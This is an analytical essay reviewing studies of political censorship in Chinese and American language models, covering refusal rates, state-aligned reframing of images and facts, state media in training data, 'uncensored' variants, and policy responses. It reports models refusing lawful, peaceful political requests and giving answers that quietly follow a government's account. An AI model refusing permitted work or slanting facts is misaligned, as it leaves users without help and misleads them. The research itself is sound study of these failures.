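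The 30 questions do less to rule out the training-data explanation. Pan and Xu confirmed that the topics were less sensitive by checking that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. Chinese training data on these topics is therefore also plentiful, and a model trained on no text about the other topics would produce the same pattern. The best argument against this explanation is that language models don't usually apologise and decline when they lack information, although the study would count "I do not know" as a refusal.

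The third comparison is over time. A version of ChatGLM that predates the Interim Measures refused 10% of the questions, while the three Chinese models released afterwards refused 32% to 60%. The American models showed little difference over the same period. But the comparison relies on one earlier Chinese model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might explain its openness. Companies also had warning, since the CAC had published a draft in April 2023, according to *China* (2023), a Library of Congress summary of the rules.

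None of these tests can show that regulation caused the gap, because every Chinese company that serves the mainland public is under the same rules. A causal estimate would need similar companies that aren't under those rules, or several versions of the same model from before and after August 2023. Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and doesn't establish causation. Pan went further in the interview with Truex, describing "a very clear change after the policy came out". The article's evidence for a change over time comes from a single early model, so its more cautious wording is better supported.

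Still, the rules require companies to restrict this content, and the regulator has described companies doing so. These restrictions probably explain at least some of the gap, but how much is unknown.

The study may also understate the censorship people in China experience, because Pan and Xu tested most models through an API. When they used the public services by hand, some deleted whole conversations or suspended accounts after repeated questions. Ernie Bot, for example, suggested changing the topic and then erased the earlier exchange from the user's history. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study of this kind of blocking, argues that training a model is too unreliable by itself to satisfy China's censorship rules, so providers also need other controls.

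### The same request in Beijing and Atlanta

Most of the models in Pan and Xu's study are now several generations old. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They first compared political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with equally harmful non-political requests. If Chinese models are especially likely to refuse political requests, the gap between Chinese and American refusal rates should be wider for those requests.

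It was wider by 18.4 percentage points, but this is very weak evidence of a difference between Chinese and American models in general. With four models on each side, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels "Chinese" and "American", and about a quarter of them produce a gap at least this large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two most permissive American models, reduces the gap to −0.9, which shows that a comparison between countries can depend on which few models represent each one. These results don't contradict Pan and Xu, who asked factual questions about China and not for help with authoritarian schemes.

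The second experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests from an ordinary citizen about lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in a fictional place. The versions differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, compared with 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution about politics would not explain this difference, because it would apply equally to both countries.

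The experiment also varied whether the citizen wanted help organising other people, for instance through a petition drive or a strike, or only help researching and writing something alone. Chinese models refused 59.7% of the organising requests and 32.6% of the others. Even when the aim was to support the government, organising raised the refusal rate from 23.6% to 53.7%. For non-political events such as a charity book drive, it raised the rate by only 8 percentage points.

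This resembles what Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts found on Chinese social media more than a decade ago. Censors there often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could mobilise people, whether the posts supported or opposed the government. The models are less selective, and refused 42% of requests that opposed a government policy without trying to organise anyone. Yet when asked to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them non-mobilising 95% of the time. A plausible reason for the refusals is that a company risks punishment if its model allows too much, but risks very little if it refuses too much. A government can learn where people are unhappy by tolerating some criticism, but a model's refusal to help write that criticism doesn't provide this information.

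American models showed weaker versions of both patterns. They refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none about other places, and their refusal rate rose by 14.5 percentage points when a request involved organising. Chinese regulation can't easily explain these refusals. The developers may have taught the models that political organising in China could put the user in danger, or the models may have learned the association from their training text. Either could also account for part of the effect in Chinese models, so censorship may not explain all of the difference between 86.1% and 24.0%.

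When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising mattered about as much as before, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. Part of the reason is that the models expressed their reluctance differently. In Chinese, 23% of the answers deflected, for example by recommending official channels or hedging so heavily that they were little help, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as unhelpful widens the gap again, though not to its size in English. (Two AI reviewers scored the Chinese answers, and the researchers describe that scoring as preliminary.)

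### From refusal to reframing

State-aligned framing is harder for users to notice than deflection, which leaves them without what they asked for. A model that uses this framing answers fluently but advances the government's official account. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in models that interpret images. They showed seven Chinese and two non-Chinese models photographs on sensitive subjects, or named the subject in text, and collected 21,708 responses in Chinese and English. One model described a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade, and another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

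Chinese models framed their answers this way in 12.9% of trials and the other models in 4.0%. The ratio depends on which AI model scored the answers. It was about three to one in the main scores, from Claude Opus 4.7, but only 1.6 in those from GPT-5.5. The language of the prompt had a more consistent effect. Framing appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, and every model did it more often in Chinese. Relative to a model's origin, language mattered much more for framing than Pan and Xu found it did for refusals.

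The study's most striking result comes from four generations of Qwen, the model family made by Alibaba.

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Yang and colleagues interpret this as censorship moving from refusal to reframing, but the figures only partly support that. Refusals fell by 4.4 percentage points between the first and last generations while framing rose by 28.2, so most of the new framing must have appeared in answers to questions that the oldest model would also have answered, often by leaving the facts out.

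Better technology might explain some of the rise. A model can't apply the government's framing to a protest it doesn't recognise, and newer models probably recognise more protests. They also write about four times as much, which leaves more room for framing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the four models differ in size and the last has a new architecture, and they present the trend as descriptive. All four are small models that can run on an ordinary computer, so the trend may not hold for Alibaba's largest ones.

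Framing is also hard to score. Three human experts agreed only moderately about it, and the AI scorers missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table, but the trend could be either steeper or flatter.

These results are a problem for any measure of censorship that relies on refusals. In Yang and colleagues' data, a search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but under 5% of the answers with state-aligned framing. Pan and Xu's accuracy score would catch some of the rest, since their example of avoidance is much like state-aligned framing. But the score is meant to detect answers that are completely wrong, and an answer can name the right person and event and still give the government's version of what happened. Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that Qwen had become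 about half as restrictive over four generations, even though the share of answers with state-aligned framing rose almost sevenfold.

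## How censored models spread and what governance could do

Alibaba has published more than 460 open-weight Qwen models (Fortune 2026), and developers in many countries build on them. How much Chinese censorship these developers import depends on where in the system it happens.

Some censorship happens in filters, separate programs that check what a user types and what the model answers. They run on the provider's computers, so a developer who downloads the model's weights (its trained parameters) doesn't get them. But restrictions learned in training are in the weights, so every copy of the model has them. These restrictions can also pass to new models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) describes research that found signs of censorship on political questions in several languages, both in DeepSeek's R1 and in models distilled from it, meaning models that learned from R1's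 answers.

| What a person abroad uses | Chinese service filters | Learned restrictions | State media in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's chatbot or API | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| A product running a downloaded Chinese model | No | Likely | Likely |
| A model from another country | No | Possible, if it learned from a Chinese model's answers | Likely |

Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, and it refused to answer, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A user could easily fail to recognize this as censorship. One refusal isn't enough to tell whether a filter or the model itself was responsible. A travel company running its own copy of DeepSeek wouldn't have the problem if a filter was responsible, but if it was the model, customers would get the same refusal and the company might not know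 why.

Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies could unintentionally spread censorship this way. They point to GeoGPT, a Qwen-based chatbot for geologists, but they rely on a newspaper report of concerns about it rather than a test of its answers. They expect the harm to fall mostly on people who know little about a subject, such as students looking for basic facts, who may not notice what is missing. Someone who asks about Tiananmen to test a chatbot already knows what happened there.

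### How widely developers use Chinese models

Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, reported this spring that China had passed the United States in monthly and overall downloads. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) puts the Chinese share at 41%. Alibaba told Fortune in August that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, whereas Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026.

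Downloads are a poor measure of foreign use because automated systems can fetch the same model many times and the totals include downloads within China. Derivatives, which are new models made from an existing one, are more informative, but the counts differ. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

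The clearest figures for a single foreign country come from South Korea. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports on a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. The study covered 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023, and 35.9% were based on American models. Ma writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but the article takes its figures from South Korean newspapers. The study counts models, not users, and many of these models may have hardly any users.

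### State media in training data

People who never use a Chinese model can still encounter Chinese state media content through other models, because developers everywhere train on text from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traced this influence through six studies.

Waight and colleagues started with about 730,000 Chinese articles. Most were newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions,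 the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested the companies' models indirectly, by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The state media phrases were therefore probably in the models' training data.

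To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training on different sets of Chinese documents to Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web pages had smaller effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy.

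The commercial models behaved as one would expect if the same thing had happened to them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the question wasn't about China. With an AI model as judge, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results.

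The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favour its government when asked in its own language instead of English. The models were old, but the researchers repeated the memorisation, language and cross-country studies on newer ones and got the same results.

Of the six studies, only the experiment with Llama shows cause and effect, and it used an unrealistic amount of propaganda. Every document in the scripted set was state propaganda, and the model was trained on the set after its main training, whereas such text makes up a small share of a normal dataset. The commercial models' answers could also differ because people who write in Chinese are, on average, more positive about China for reasons unrelated to state media. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study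 is decisive and argue that state media is the best explanation for all six together. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size in commercial models remains unknown.

Language mattered less in Pan and Xu's study, but that comparison counted refusals, and a model's answers can become more favourable to a government without the model refusing any questions.

The problem may be worse in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched web training data against a database of state media outlets and found that these outlets supplied up to 17.8% of all Uyghur text. Ahmed and colleagues found censorship bias in every model they tested, and warn that it exposes Chinese speakers abroad to a harm that would otherwise have fallen mainly on people inside China.

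Waight and colleagues believe that Beijing's influence on foreign models has so far been unintentional, and none of this evidence shows otherwise. But governments now have a reason to try to influence models deliberately. State media is usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

### What "uncensored" versions leave in place

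Hobbyists publish modified versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse requests, and some users assume these versions are free of political censorship. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested this assumption by comparing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American model from NVIDIA, with an "uncensored" version of each. The test used 22 pairs of opposing statements, mostly about Taiwan. Scores run from −1 (always takes Beijing's position) to +1 (always takes Taiwan's).

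Removing Qwen's refusals didn't remove what it had learned to say. The uncensored version no longer refused any questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and its scores rose by 0.21 to 0.34. But it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, whether asked in English, the simplified characters used in mainland China or the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

The uncensored version of NVIDIA's model barely differed from the original, but the original had a bias that a test in English would miss. Asked in simplified characters whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, it answered yes with a probability of 0.91. The probability was 0.06 in traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap. Web text is a likely source of the bias. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, Ko found that passages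 about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones.

Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and uses Taiwan's constitution as the standard for factual questions, a choice Beijing would dispute. The difference between 0.91 and 0.06 doesn't depend on that choice, since the two questions differ only in their characters. The study covers just two pairs of heavily compressed models, though.

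American models also avoid criticising foreign autocrats. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models, most of them American, for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of those about freer countries. The board sent the requests from Australia, where none of those laws apply.

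The averages hide large differences between models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about any country. These companies all train on much the same web, so the refusals are probably due in large part to choices each company made later. Some refusals may be meant to protect users, but the board couldn't determine the causes.

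### Testing models from every country

Pan and Xu offer their 145 questions as a benchmark for other researchers to update, and they warn about products built on Chinese models. They don't propose a policy programme, so the case for independent audits is an inference from their work and the later studies.

An auditor looking for these problems would have to ask the same questions in several languages and scripts, and include comparable questions about other countries. Testing both the provider's service and a downloaded copy would distinguish the service's filters from restrictions the model has learned. The auditor would have to score framing as well as refusals, since Yang and colleagues found that newer Qwen models refused less but framed more answers the government's way.

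Framing is hard to score by machine because an answer that reports or denies a claim can contain the same keywords as one that endorses it. Ko found that keyword-based scoring rules, including Ko's own, marked the models closest to Taiwan's position as failing, mostly because those models had attributed Beijing's claim to Beijing or denied it. Auditors would do better to check for particular facts, such as whether an answer about 1989 mentions that the army fired on civilians.

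Small tests can mislead as well. In the earlier bilingual study, DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and one of ten in English. With only ten questions, a gap that size would arise by chance at least one time in eight, so it only weakly supports Ko's inference from such results that Chinese companies deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. A larger set of questions would help, and auditors should keep part of it secret, because a company can train its model to pass questions it has seen.

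An audit of this kind should cover models from every country. A rule that applied only to models from China would have missed NVIDIA's, and it would have missed Claude's refusals to criticise Xi. Auditors can apply the same test to every model without assuming that all are equally biased. If Chinese models are worse on Chinese politics, as Pan and Xu's results suggest, the test will show it.

### Telling users and buyers

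The Oversight Board proposes that AI companies tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and which country's restriction was responsible. Companies should also publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models. Social media offers a precedent, since in 2024 Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts at a government's request.

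A model can't be relied on to write this notice itself. The board found that some models cited a general policy against criticising world leaders when asked about Xi or the Saudi crown prince, and then criticised Trump without mentioning any such policy. The notice has to come from the provider's software. This works well for filters, because the provider knows when one has blocked an answer, but badly for learned restrictions, because nothing detectable happens when a model leaves the Great Firewall out of an answer. Users of a downloaded model therefore need a warning about the model as a whole.

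Disclosure to buyers could provide one. The board wants developers to give business and government customers standard documentation, and Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that Waight and colleagues want companies to be open about their training data. Companies could also name a product's base model and the content rules that applied to that model's developer. This would take very little effort, since a company knows which model it downloaded, and buyers would then know what to test for.

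It would also let the company correct known problems. In Ko's experiment, four sentences of standing instructions raised the uncensored Qwen's score to between 0.93 and 0.97. But someone has to know about a bias before writing such instructions, and the instructions correct it only on the topics that person thought of.

NVIDIA disclosed in its documentation that it tested for unwanted bias only in English and that some of the later training data came from Chinese models, but Ko could not tell from this whether those data caused the bias about Taiwan. Fuller disclosure of training data would be a big change for the industry. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

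Chinese law may also forbid Chinese developers to publish the regulator's instructions or their lists of blocked terms. This is a serious objection to any rule that requires a full account of a model's censorship. However, a foreign company can still name its base model without permission from anyone in China. The Interim Measures are public, and an auditor can test a model's answers without the developer's help.

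Most uses of language models have nothing to do with politics, and a company that wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to care what its model writes about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The Great Wall example shows that censorship can affect ordinary requests, but nobody has measured how often it does. Given this uncertainty, testing models before buying them is a better policy than restricting them generally. A school system buying a history tutor could test it on Chinese history in the languages its students speak, while a ministry buying a coding assistant could skip that test. The Oversight Board's concern about governments that rely on these products is a reason for such tests, although the board asks only for documentation.

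### Bans and trade rules

A ban on Chinese models would be simple to announce but expensive. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 on one web design test, 凤凰网 reports, at a list price of $4.40 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, compared with $50. The South Korean figures suggest how many developers would have to start again. A ban would also be hard to enforce against models that people have already copied and modified, and it would leave state media in the training data of every other model. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. The evidence on censorship gives little reason to reverse that decision. (Worries about data sent to Chinese services are a separate matter and don't arise with a model that runs on the buyer's own computers.)

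Surveillance AI is a better candidate for trade rules, because the people it harms usually have no say in the purchase. Beraja and colleagues suggest modelling such rules on those for products with global externalities, meaning harms that cross borders and affect people other than the buyer and seller. They found that autocracies and weak democracies buy more Chinese systems during unrest. This supports checks on who is buying and when, such as requiring a licence for sales to police forces during a crackdown, more directly than it supports a general ban.

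The results would probably be modest. China is the largest exporter, so a government that American companies turn away could buy from Chinese ones unless Beijing also restricted sales. A rule limited to facial recognition also wouldn't cover most of the technology that Xu studied.
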